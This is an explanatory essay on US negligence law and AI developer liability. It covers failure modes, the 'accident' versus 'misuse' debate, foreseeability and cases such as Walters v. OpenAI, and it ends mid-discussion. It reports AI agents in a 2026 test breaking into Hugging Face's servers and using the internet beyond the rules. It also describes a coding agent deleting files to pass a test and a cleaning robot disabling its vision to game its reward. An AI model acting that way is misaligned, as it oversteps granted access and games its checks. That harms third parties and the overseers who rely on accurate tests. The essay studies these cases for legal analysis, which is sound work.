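# When unintended AI failures are evidence of developer negligence

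## What counts as an accident and what counts as negligence

Negligence law makes people and firms pay for harm they cause through carelessness. It is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. It applies to AI developers just as it applies to drivers, surgeons and landlords. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Stricter rules exist for defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

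Machine-learning systems often do harm that nobody intended, but lack of intent is almost no defence in a negligence case. A court still has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have recognised the risk beforehand (foreseeability) and done something about it. The answer depends a good deal on how the system failed. Researchers have described some kinds of failure for a decade, and a firm whose system fails in one of those ways will struggle to claim that it was surprised. Even a careful firm might have missed other kinds.

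### How machine-learning systems go wrong

In machine learning, the programmer sets up a process that finds the rules instead of writing them directly, as in ordinary software. A model, as Ramakrishnan explains, is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and its behaviour depends on a vast array of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the correct one, and changes the weights so that the next output will be slightly closer. To train a language model, the algorithm might feed in "The cat sat on a" and check whether the model produces "mat", then do the same with an enormous number of other sentences. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward function instead of correct answers. This function scores what the system does, and the algorithm adjusts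 the weights to favour whatever scored well.

The developer chooses the data and the objective, and the training algorithm sets the model's weights. Nobody can tell from the finished weights what the model will do in a new situation. When the model causes harm, people can seldom trace it to a faulty line of code, so arguments about fault tend to focus on the data, the objective and the testing.

Three failure modes, or recurring ways that a kind of system goes wrong, come up often in those arguments. One is goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the system an objective that differs from what the developer wants. Usually this happens because what matters is hard to measure, so the developer uses a measurable stand-in, or proxy. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), imagine a wildfire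 near Los Angeles. A truck blocks the freeway, and navigation apps look for another route using low traffic as a proxy for a good one, which normally works well enough. The apps send drivers down side streets that are empty because the authorities have evacuated them, and the fire traps the cars.

In specification gaming, or reward hacking, a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, and the robot disables its own vision so that it finds none.

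Weak robustness is a different problem. A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in, a difference engineers call distribution shift. In another of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical cases, a firm trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face close to the windshield. Engineers step in front of speeding taxis on a test range, and the taxis stop. Then several cities put Bruce Springsteen's face on the sides of their buses to advertise a tour, and taxis across the country start braking hard beside buses, causing thousands of collisions.

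The remaining failure mode is unrepresentative data, meaning training or test data in which some people or situations are missing or too rare. Arnold and Toner also describe a case of this, though they do not present it as one. In it, millions of Americans download an app that checks photographs of their skin for early signs of cancer and use it to decide whether to see a doctor. The app did very well in the developer's field tests. A few years later, public health researchers notice a sharp rise in late-stage skin cancer among Black patients, with thousands of additional diagnoses and hundreds of deaths. An inquiry finds that the developer trained and field-tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and that it is much less accurate on dark skin.

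Arnold and Toner classify this failure under robustness, as an instance of distribution shift. They had little choice, because their three categories are robustness, specification and assurance (whether people can monitor and control a system while it runs), and none of these is about data. Amodei and colleagues also group poorly curated training data with distribution shift. The classification is not wrong, since American users did differ from the people in the data. But "shift" suggests that the world changed after the developer finished its work, and nothing changed in this case. Black Americans were part of the market on the day the app went on sale, and a developer that looked through its own images could have seen how few showed dark skin.

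The app could even be classed as a case of misspecification, because average accuracy is a poor proxy for what some users need. Suppose that 3 per cent of the test images show dark skin, and that the app judges 60 per cent of these correctly and 95 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.97 × 95 + 0.03 × 60, or about 94 per cent, so a developer that aims at average accuracy will see almost no sign of trouble.

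So the labels overlap, and it matters little which one we choose. They are useful mainly because they suggest different precautions. A developer worried about robustness might build the app to detect unfamiliar kinds of images and give no assessment of them. A developer worried about data would collect more images of dark skin, or at least measure the error separately for each group (subgroup testing). A patient's lawyer would probably focus on the data, because it is easier to show a jury what the developer left out of a dataset than what it should have foreseen.

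### The elements of negligence

According to Fathom, an organisation that writes on AI policy, a defendant may be liable if it owed a duty of care, its conduct fell short of that duty, and the shortfall injured the plaintiff. A patient who sued the maker of the skin-cancer app would therefore have to establish duty, breach, causation and harm. She would have little difficulty with duty and harm. The main dispute would be over breach, because the developer did test its app, but on the wrong people. Causation is also harder to prove than it looks. The statistics show thousands of extra late diagnoses among Black patients, but she would have to show that hers was one of them. To do that, she would have to show that the app reassured her and that she would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

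The title of Zipursky (2009), *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, lists the three places where foreseeability can matter. Breach is the least controversial. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, publishes Restatements that summarise US common law and are often followed by courts. Section 3 of the Third Restatement of Torts (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*) equates negligence with a lack of reasonable care and lists the main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk.

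Judge Learned Hand expressed much the same weighing as an inequality in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant who omits the precaution is careless when B < P × L. Juries do not do the multiplication, and the numbers are rarely available, but the inequality helps explain why a developer with millions of users has less excuse for skipping a cheap test. The test costs about the same regardless of the number of users, while the expected loss grows with each one.

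American states differ on whether foreseeability is part of the duty question. Where it is, a judge can dismiss a case before it reaches a jury because the defendant could not have foreseen harm to this plaintiff. The Third Restatement excludes foreseeability from the decision on duty (Steenson, 2023). Under its section 7, courts presume a duty if the defendant's conduct created a risk of physical harm (Stapleton, 2009). The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* in 2009. *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?* (Sloven, 2015) describes how the court told Iowa judges to leave foreseeability out when they decide on duty, which leaves the issue to the factfinder, normally a jury. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but must do so later, at more expense, and to laypeople.

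Proximate cause limits liability to harms of the general kind that made the conduct careless. Even if the developer of a skin-cancer app was careless about its data, a user who sprains an ankle while twisting to photograph a mole on his back has no claim. It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm, and for AI this may be the largest difficulty. The developer could easily foresee that the app would misjudge some users, but needed a little more thought to foresee that it would miss melanomas on dark skin.

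The harm element excludes more AI cases than one might expect. An article in Lawfare explains that the general duty of care covers physical injury and property damage, while the duties covering reputation and emotional harm are more limited. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage, mostly falls outside the duty. Ramakrishnan illustrates this rule with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case in which a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit. The court refused compensation because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Severe emotional distress counts only in a few narrow situations, such as seeing a close relative killed. Most common-law courts also treat false imprisonment as a wrong only if it is intentional.

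Ramakrishnan imagines a shop that uses an AI system to detain suspected shoplifters. The developer negligently failed to test the system, and it locks in a customer who has done nothing suspicious. Under orthodox doctrine, she has no negligence claim against the developer, however careless it was, an outcome Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole".

Most biased decisions cause this kind of harm. When a model ranks a loan applicant too low or filters out a job application, the applicant loses money, opportunities and dignity but isn't physically injured. Discrimination statutes may help such people, but negligence law mostly will not. Among the real incidents that Arnold and Toner mention, wrongful arrests after false matches by police facial recognition deprived people of their liberty rather than injuring them physically, so a negligence claim would be difficult. A racially biased algorithm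 that hospitals used to identify high-risk patients may have led to worse care, which can cause injury, so a patient could at least begin a claim. The skin-cancer app avoids this problem because it causes bodily harm, which makes it a convenient example of harm from unrepresentative data, but possibly not a typical one.

The limit is unlikely to disappear soon. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out principles for courts and legislatures, covers only bodily injury and property damage for now. Ramakrishnan, one of its two reporters (the scholars who draft the text), has argued in his own article for a wider duty, which would require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. That duty would help someone defrauded by a chatbot much more than someone underrated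 by a credit model.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In AI safety research, Amodei and colleagues called such failures accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, "are not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors. Because this definition includes carelessness, an accident can be somebody's fault, and the examples suggest that it often will be.

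By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse, where misuse means using a system unethically, for instance by faking a video for political disruption. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division was incomplete because both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, either a person with bad motives or an engineer who needed more patience, competence or caution. Sometimes the risk would have stayed about the same whatever one person did, because competition and incentives were pushing everyone the same way. They called this the structural perspective and compared it to asking why a slope had become so steep rather than what set off the avalanche.

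Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural pressure behind an apparent accident is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck and killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. They write that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system, and that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

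The technical explanation was partly right, though. Nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, Fortune (2019) reported that documents from the federal investigation showed the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk. So the crash was a failure of robustness as well as a product of bad incentives.

Structural causes are hard to fit into negligence law. Pressure from rivals may explain why a firm switched off a brake, but it does not excuse the firm. But if the whole industry is under the same pressure, the firm's conduct will look normal beside its competitors', and courts accept normal practice as some evidence of reasonable care. According to normal accident theory, a related idea from sociology, complex and tightly coupled systems will eventually break down no matter who runs them. Someone who believes this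 will be slower to infer anything about a developer from a single failure.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to both terms. He is writing about existential risk (x-risk), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, but his objection also applies to smaller disasters. Unless regulation prevents it, he expects any technology that can seriously harm outsiders to be deployed recklessly and negligently by default. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. In his view, the word also absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He rejects "misuse" as well, because hardly anyone sets out to destroy the world.

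He also wrote that "Failing to predict the particular failure mode encountered is no excuse." This is attractive as a moral claim, but negligence law requires that the defendant could have foreseen at least the general kind of harm, and the parties will fight over how broadly to define that kind.

Several readers of Krueger's post disagreed with him that the word "accident" implies nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people often blame each other for accidents. He gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also cited President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which used the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. When a child breaks a vase and protests that it was an accident, Byrnes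 added, the parents will probably accept that the child did not mean it but still say the child should have been more careful.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought that when a product fails, "accident" suggests that the company is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like it cleared people of blame, because it places the problem in a situation rather than in any person or company. He did agree that outside the deployment of a product or technology, "accident" can suggest that nobody is to blame. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers alone leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He later clarified that he mainly objects to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two possibilities,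 and Byrnes agreed. Their remaining disagreement was largely about what "accident" connotes, which Byrnes acknowledged might depend on dialect or profession.

Journalists had already had the same argument about car crashes. In April 2016 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newspapers follow, advised reporters to avoid "accident" when someone claims or proves negligence, because the word "can be read as exonerating the person responsible". The Christian Science Monitor's *A new crash program on safety* quoted a campaigner who welcomed the change. She thought reporters who wrote "accident" were treating traffic deaths as inevitable, like bad weather.

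Sullum (2016), in *Crashes Caused by Negligence Are Still Accidents*, replied that "accident" means only that nobody intended the crash. He cites a Merriam-Webster definition, "an unfortunate event resulting especially from carelessness or ignorance", and wrote that when he hears the word, he thinks somebody screwed up. Dropping the word would blur the difference between hurting people on purpose and hurting them without meaning to, which matters a great deal in criminal law and ordinary life.

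The Associated Press and Sullum disagree less than they seem to. The Associated Press warned about how readers may take the word "accident". Sullum granted that they may take it that way, but his point was about what the word means, and on that he and Byrnes seem to be right. The advice also applies as soon as anyone claims negligence. A writer who follows it for AI failures will change the description of an event when somebody files a lawsuit, before anyone knows whether the developer was careless. It is safer to use "accident" for a harmful event that nobody intended, and to decide separately whether the developer took enough care.

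One of Sullum's arguments applies less well to AI. Jeff Larason, a Massachusetts highway safety official, had said that crashes by drunk drivers are "wholly predictable" and therefore not accidents. Sullum answered that they are predictable in the aggregate, but that the individual driver does not expect to crash. That is fair to the driver, but a company that releases one model to millions of people deals in the aggregate. Although it may not know which user the skin-cancer app will fail, it can find out roughly how many users the app will fail and what they have in common. This does not make the harm intentional, but it makes "we did not expect it" a weaker defense for a developer than for a driver.

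Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, suggested that if people start using an alternative label such as "recklessness risk", researchers who don't feel reckless at work will conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. But developers can be negligent without feeling reckless. Whether a harm was unintended depends on what the people responsible wanted and knew, while negligence depends on how their conduct compares with what a reasonable developer would have done in their place. Whether an engineer is conscientious or cynical doesn't settle whether they met that standard.

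The same event can be both an accident and negligence, and the Tempe crash probably was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from growing complacent about the automation, and it traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, go slightly too far when they report the safety culture as the official cause, but they are right that Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads and had to expect it to fail. Managers could review how operators behaved behind the wheel but rarely did. The NTSB does not decide legal liability, so its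 findings are not a verdict of negligence. Nobody at Uber meant to kill Elaine Herzberg, but that does not help decide whether the company took reasonable care over its operators, its brakes and the people crossing the road.

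## The view that a well-documented failure points to fault

Some legal scholars think a developer has little excuse when its system fails in a well-known way. The research on such failures is public, and the large developers describe many of them in the reports they publish with new models. If a firm knows the research, sees the failure in its own tests and releases the system anyway, it can hardly argue to a jury that the harm was unforeseeable.

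A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) applies this reasoning to alignment failures, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend. Its author accepts that nobody can easily predict which alignment failure will occur, but thinks it fair to ask only whether companies could foresee the general type of risk, because they know the problem is inherent to AI and distribute their systems anyway. If the test were whether they could foresee the specific failure, they could use the alignment problem itself as a defence.

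### Opacity as a choice

Cecil Abungu, a researcher at Cambridge and the Institute for Law and AI, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). He imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer will argue that a dangerous scheduling mistake was foreseeable. The developer's lawyer will reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake, because it came from an obscure interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the court accepts the developer's description, the family loses, and the developer benefits from having built an unpredictable system.

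Abungu replies that developers chose the unpredictability. He takes the premise from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*. In computer science, abstraction means defining a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, so its users can ignore what happens inside. For example, a programmer can call a function that squares numbers without knowing whether it multiplies or adds repeatedly. But whoever draws the boundary of a component also divides up responsibility. If the maker of a coffee machine specifies filtered water, a customer who uses tap water is to blame for bad coffee, but if the maker specifies only "water", the customer can blame the machine.

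Selbst and colleagues apply this to tumour-detection software. The developer trained the software on evenly lit images, and it makes a wrong diagnosis when a doctor uses an image taken with a bright light in the room. If the developer defined the input simply as "images", the doctor had no reason to worry about the lighting. Selbst and colleagues want courts to ask why the developer chose that definition, since the reason usually has to do with engineering or sales. Courts do not always ask this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence, but showed no interest in how the developer had built it.

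Selbst and colleagues accept that such questions may not end with a developer at fault. They leave open whether the lighting problem was unforeseeable to both the doctor and the developer, or whether AI errors are so common that a court should treat them as foreseeable in general. They also point out that a hospital may be able to take better pictures more cheaply than a developer can prepare for every kind of light.

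Abungu is much less tentative. Developers build agents on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, because transformers perform well, even though nobody can follow how their billions of parameters interact. Developers could have used decision trees, rule-based systems or shallow neural networks, which are easier to inspect. Autonomy is also a choice, in his view, because a developer who uses reinforcement learning gives up specifying what the model will do in every situation. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and argues that their side effects should not excuse developers from liability.

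Abungu compares this to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct had left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The comparison is imperfect because the motel had broken a safety law, so the family had already established negligence and needed help only with causation. Abungu wants courts to help plaintiffs before anyone has shown that the developer was careless.

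Abungu considers three objections. The first is that these systems are inherently opaque because they develop capabilities nobody designed. He answers that developers could reduce opacity significantly if they thought harder about what to abstract away, but he does not show by how much. The second is that AI companies invest heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He calls this a reaction to a problem they created while putting performance first. The third is that building systems this way must be reasonable because the whole industry does it. His answer to this is the most convincing of the three, because courts have long held that an entire industry's custom can be careless.

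### A change at the duty stage

Abungu's proposal is modest. It covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It also changes only the duty element of negligence, where most American state courts still consider foreseeability. Some of those courts, including New York's, look closely at the particular facts, and a judge there could dismiss the hospital case before a jury heard it.

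Abungu proposes that those courts treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. In Iowa and Nebraska, which follow the Third Restatement, he would allow policy reasons to defeat the presumption of duty only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. He proposes no change in Oregon, where courts already presume foreseeability in effect. There is precedent for his proposal in Kentucky, whose courts moved away from the fact-heavy approach largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims.

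The dead patient's family would get a trial but might lose it. The jury would still decide breach and proximate cause, and it would hear how the developer tested the agent and whether the hospital had modified it.

Abungu's focus on duty fits his argument a little awkwardly. If developers chose unpredictability and should answer for it, that choice would seem to matter most at breach, where the jury asks whether it was reasonable. Abungu admits that his argument extends beyond duty, but he starts there because that is where courts can end a claim early. He is probably right about the procedure, but his reform then supports a weaker conclusion than the view needs. A documented failure mode would get the plaintiff to a jury, which would still need some reason to think that the developer had been careless. It is also hard to imagine an agent injuring someone in a way that falls outside his broad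 category, so foreseeability at the duty stage would no longer distinguish one developer from another.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Abungu builds on two scholars who think a plaintiff does not need to prove much foresight on the developer's part. One is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. Abungu reports that Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm. Weil suggests this for proximate cause rather than duty. He also accepts that some failures are fairly predictable, while courts are much less certain about complex alignment failures.

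In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that the way a system failed can reveal something about what its developers knew or should have known. He was discussing how juries might estimate the risk of a much worse disaster, and he warned against inferring too much, because the developers did not know the system would fail in this particular way.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that negligence law requires only a foreseeable category of harm. Everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will misread some scans, even if nobody can predict which ones, and doctors know what can happen to a patient with a missed tumour. On this view, relying on an AI system is like taking any other risk, and courts have always been able to judge whether a risk was reasonable. Herbosch blames much of the worry about unforeseeable AI on "technological exceptionalism",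 the assumption that a new technology must be too strange for existing law. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise finds that AI has not yet displaced the ordinary doctrines of foreseeability and proximate cause.

Herbosch's argument relies on the systems he has in mind doing specific tasks, which makes their harms easy to list. He concedes that this could change as agents become more autonomous. His description suits a tumour detector better than the agents that firms now sell, which can browse the web, write software and spend money. A developer of such agents can foresee "some kind of harm from an error", but that gives them little idea of what to guard against.

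### The language of "rogue" agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI companies described the agents as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned", and much of the public discussion of the official inquiries used the same words. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that these words are wrong and can obstruct an investigation. They write that a model has no independent intent and that its outputs result from human decisions. Investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did will soon be discussing a novel scientific puzzle, which suits the model's developer.

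People who hold this view would look first at those who set the goals, loosened the restrictions and saw the alerts. Using mostly OpenAI's own disclosures, they count about nine weeks between the first warning signs and the final shutdown, and note that OpenAI resumed the tests two days after an alert revealed a serious security breach in an internal system. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards.

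Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a similar point about autonomy in *Operational Agency*. They worry that a system's independence can shield the people behind it by obscuring what those people could foresee. They want courts to examine the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care those people took.

This is good advice for an investigator, and it resembles Krueger's complaint about the word "accident". But the model's behaviour still matters. If staff had seen a model do the same thing before, that is some of the best evidence that they could foresee it. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline begins with such an observation, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet in ways the rules did not allow.

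### Developers' own documents as evidence

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it, what went wrong and which safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers at more length and explain why the developer considers them acceptable. In an American civil case, a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it. If a system card describes a coding agent that deleted files to pass a test, and the agent later deletes a hospital's records, the developer will find it hard to deny that it knew of the risk by the card's publication date.

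Proof that a developer knew of a danger could also increase the damages it owes. Weil explained in the AXRP interview that punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation, require malice or recklessness. A firm that recorded a danger and ignored it is easier to call reckless. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, would make knowledge central to the inquiry and ask how responsibly each party acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies.

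The same documents can help the developer, since they show that it looked for problems. Herbosch lists giving deployers clear information as one of a developer's main duties, so a hospital that read the warning and connected the agent to its records anyway might bear much of the blame.

This view may punish firms for candour. If a system card can be used as evidence in court, a firm's lawyers may advise its engineers to write less, or to avoid running tests that could have damaging results. The Hugging Face case gives them a reason to, because nearly everything that Nguyen and colleagues use against OpenAI comes from a few documents and a conference talk, and OpenAI itself supplied the talk and its own report. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, treats the same incident as a reason for quick disclosure, but firms will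 be slower to disclose if each disclosure helps a plaintiff.

The worry that liability will discourage firms from disclosing failures is weaker when the failures are already well documented. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable developer would have known, so a firm gains little by keeping quiet about a problem when a plaintiff can cite published research on it. A firm benefits from silence when it alone has discovered the failure, which is also when everyone else most needs to know about it.

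American evidence law already addresses a similar problem by barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because firms might otherwise be afraid to make them. That rule does not cover a risk report written before release, and extending it to such reports would hide the best evidence against a firm that knew of a danger and did nothing.

### Whether reasonable care would have helped

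A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of its board and co-author of the policy brief that discusses the skin-cancer app, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident but that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". If she is right, the incident was foreseeable but might have happened even to a careful firm. In Hand's inequality, documentation helps a plaintiff establish P and L, the probability and size of the loss. The plaintiff must also identify a precaution that would have worked and whose burden, B, was worth bearing.

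Weil takes a generous view of foreseeability but doubts that it will win many negligence cases. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, he explains that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury. He writes that under current law, simply not building or deploying the system does not count. He expects plaintiffs to find it extremely difficult to meet this requirement, which is one reason he argues for strict liability instead.

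The argument from abstraction choices has the same problem. Abungu himself says that developers often reject transparent models because they would be less accurate or harder to scale. A decision tree cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so telling the maker of a general-purpose agent to use one is close to telling it not to build the agent.

For simpler tasks, such as predicting from a table of patient records who will return to hospital within a month, a model that people can inspect may do about as well as an opaque one, and a firm that chose the opaque one should have to explain why. Herbosch thinks the explainable system is generally the more reasonable choice, because the same amount of supervision will catch more of its errors. But he does not require explainability in every case, since a complex system may bring benefits that justify its opacity. For example, a transparent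 scheduler that made more mistakes than an opaque one could delay more heart operations.

Even so, a plaintiff does not have to show that the developer could have built a model that never misbehaves. Toner writes that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents, while Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Both claims may be largely right. Perhaps nobody can train a capable model never to look for a way out of a test, but people do know how to stop a test when an alarm goes off and keep it stopped until they understand what happened.

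The hospital agent's developer had a similar option. It could have required a nurse's approval before the agent postponed any heart operation, which would take a few minutes and wouldn't require anyone to understand the model's weights. If the developer knew that such agents make dangerous scheduling mistakes and left this step out, its system card would be very damaging evidence against it. If it included the step and a tired nurse approved the change without reading it, the card would help the family's case much less.

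## The view that a failure by itself shows nothing about care

The hospital agent's developer could also admit to the patient's family that the agent made a fatal mistake, and even that everyone knows such agents make mistakes. It could still deny that the death is evidence of carelessness, because a careful firm's agent would make some mistakes too. On this view, the family needs evidence of what the developer did or failed to do.

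People have based arguments for this view on the unpredictability of learned systems, their error rates, the psychology of hindsight and the sociology of disasters. The argument from error rates is probably the best, and at least one American judge has accepted much of it.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer, made an early version of the argument in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He imagined Alef, a program that helps to run air traffic control and whose behaviour depends on how it interacts with other programs and data across a network. If Alef makes a bad decision and people die, every component may have worked as its author intended, and no author could have foreseen the combination. Karnow concluded that no one could be blamed under the test of proximate cause, which relies on what a person could reasonably foresee.

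Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, doubts that the unpredictability of learning systems will completely shield developers from liability. Some writers had suggested that such a system's behaviour could count as a superseding cause, an event so unforeseeable that it relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. But courts have been merging this doctrine into the ordinary question of proximate cause. Even in its older form, it did not protect a defendant when the risk of the intervening event was what made the defendant's conduct careless. In an example Kowert quotes from Judge Richard Posner, a zoo that lets a tiger escape is still liable when the tiger mauls someone.

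A developer that sells a system for its ability to improvise would have similar trouble blaming the improvisation. The zoo example assumes, though, that somebody left the cage open. It answers the point about causation, but the plaintiff still has to prove breach.

Andrew Selbst, whose later work on abstraction Abungu relies on, explains the unpredictability more carefully in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). The paper is mainly about doctors, drivers and financial advisers who use AI, rather than the firms that build it. Selbst distinguishes systems that copy a human ability from systems meant to exceed one. When a self-driving car hits something, anyone watching can tell that it made an error. A tool that recommends treatments based on patterns no doctor can perceive is harder to check, and if doctors could reliably second-guess it, they would have little reason to use it.

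Sometimes nobody can identify the error even afterwards. If a patient gets worse on a treatment that the tool chose, she might have done even worse on another, and nobody can go back and try it. A wrong diagnosis usually comes to light, but often through the injury itself. Selbst also describes security software that learns a network's normal traffic. If hackers are already inside the network when the software starts learning, it will treat their traffic as normal, and the staff have no independent standard to check the software against.

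Selbst writes that a doctor who receives a surprising recommendation from an AI tool must accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith". If her decision to use the tool was reasonable, he argues, a court cannot later call her careless for missing an error that no human could have detected, because that would in effect be strict liability.

Selbst thinks such errors are foreseeable in the usual legal sense, because misdiagnosis is a familiar kind of harm and the patient is an obvious potential victim. He compares the errors to a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have made the move, but AlphaGo was still playing Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense. But the user can't tell whether following the machine will hurt this particular patient, and he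 argues that this breaks the usual link between a choice and responsibility for its result. He suggests treating this as a new, practical kind of unforeseeability.

When Selbst wrote, he could say that every AI product on the market had a limited purpose. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test were closer to the bomb threat than to the strange move. That difference may not help developers much, because Selbst also noted that once people know a system could do almost anything, courts may, paradoxically, regard more of what it does as foreseeable.

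His argument is also weaker for developers than for doctors. A doctor sees one recommendation about one patient, while a developer can run the tool on thousands of old cases with known outcomes and look for patterns in its mistakes. Selbst describes a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma report symptoms early and hospitals treat them urgently. But a doctor who relied on it might have sent home someone in danger. The researchers found the problem because they had built the model so people could inspect it.

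Selbst warns that inspection reveals an error only when it conflicts with something people already know. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to believe it. He adds that engineers can rarely take an AI system apart and test the pieces, as they would with an ordinary machine. But experience helps, and medical staff at Duke's hospitals developed a feel for an AI sepsis-detection tool after using it for some time. Unpredictability is therefore a fair answer to the charge that a developer should have known the model would fail this patient, but a much weaker answer to the charge that it should have known about the problem with asthma patients in general.

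### Error rates and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Suppose a tumour detector misses 1 per cent of tumours and nobody knows how to build a better one. If hospitals use it on 200,000 patients who have tumours, it will miss about 2,000 of them. Each of those patients may be seriously injured, but none of the injuries shows that the developer did anything wrong. Selbst expects such injuries to happen regularly as errors become statistical certainties inside the technology. He sees this as a defect in negligence law, because AI could reduce total injuries while leaving the people it injures without compensation.

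A Georgia court considered the argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, but after repeated requests it produced a false account in which Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the account was untrue.

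On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted summary judgment to OpenAI, which ended the case without a trial. She gave three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had admitted he suffered no damage.

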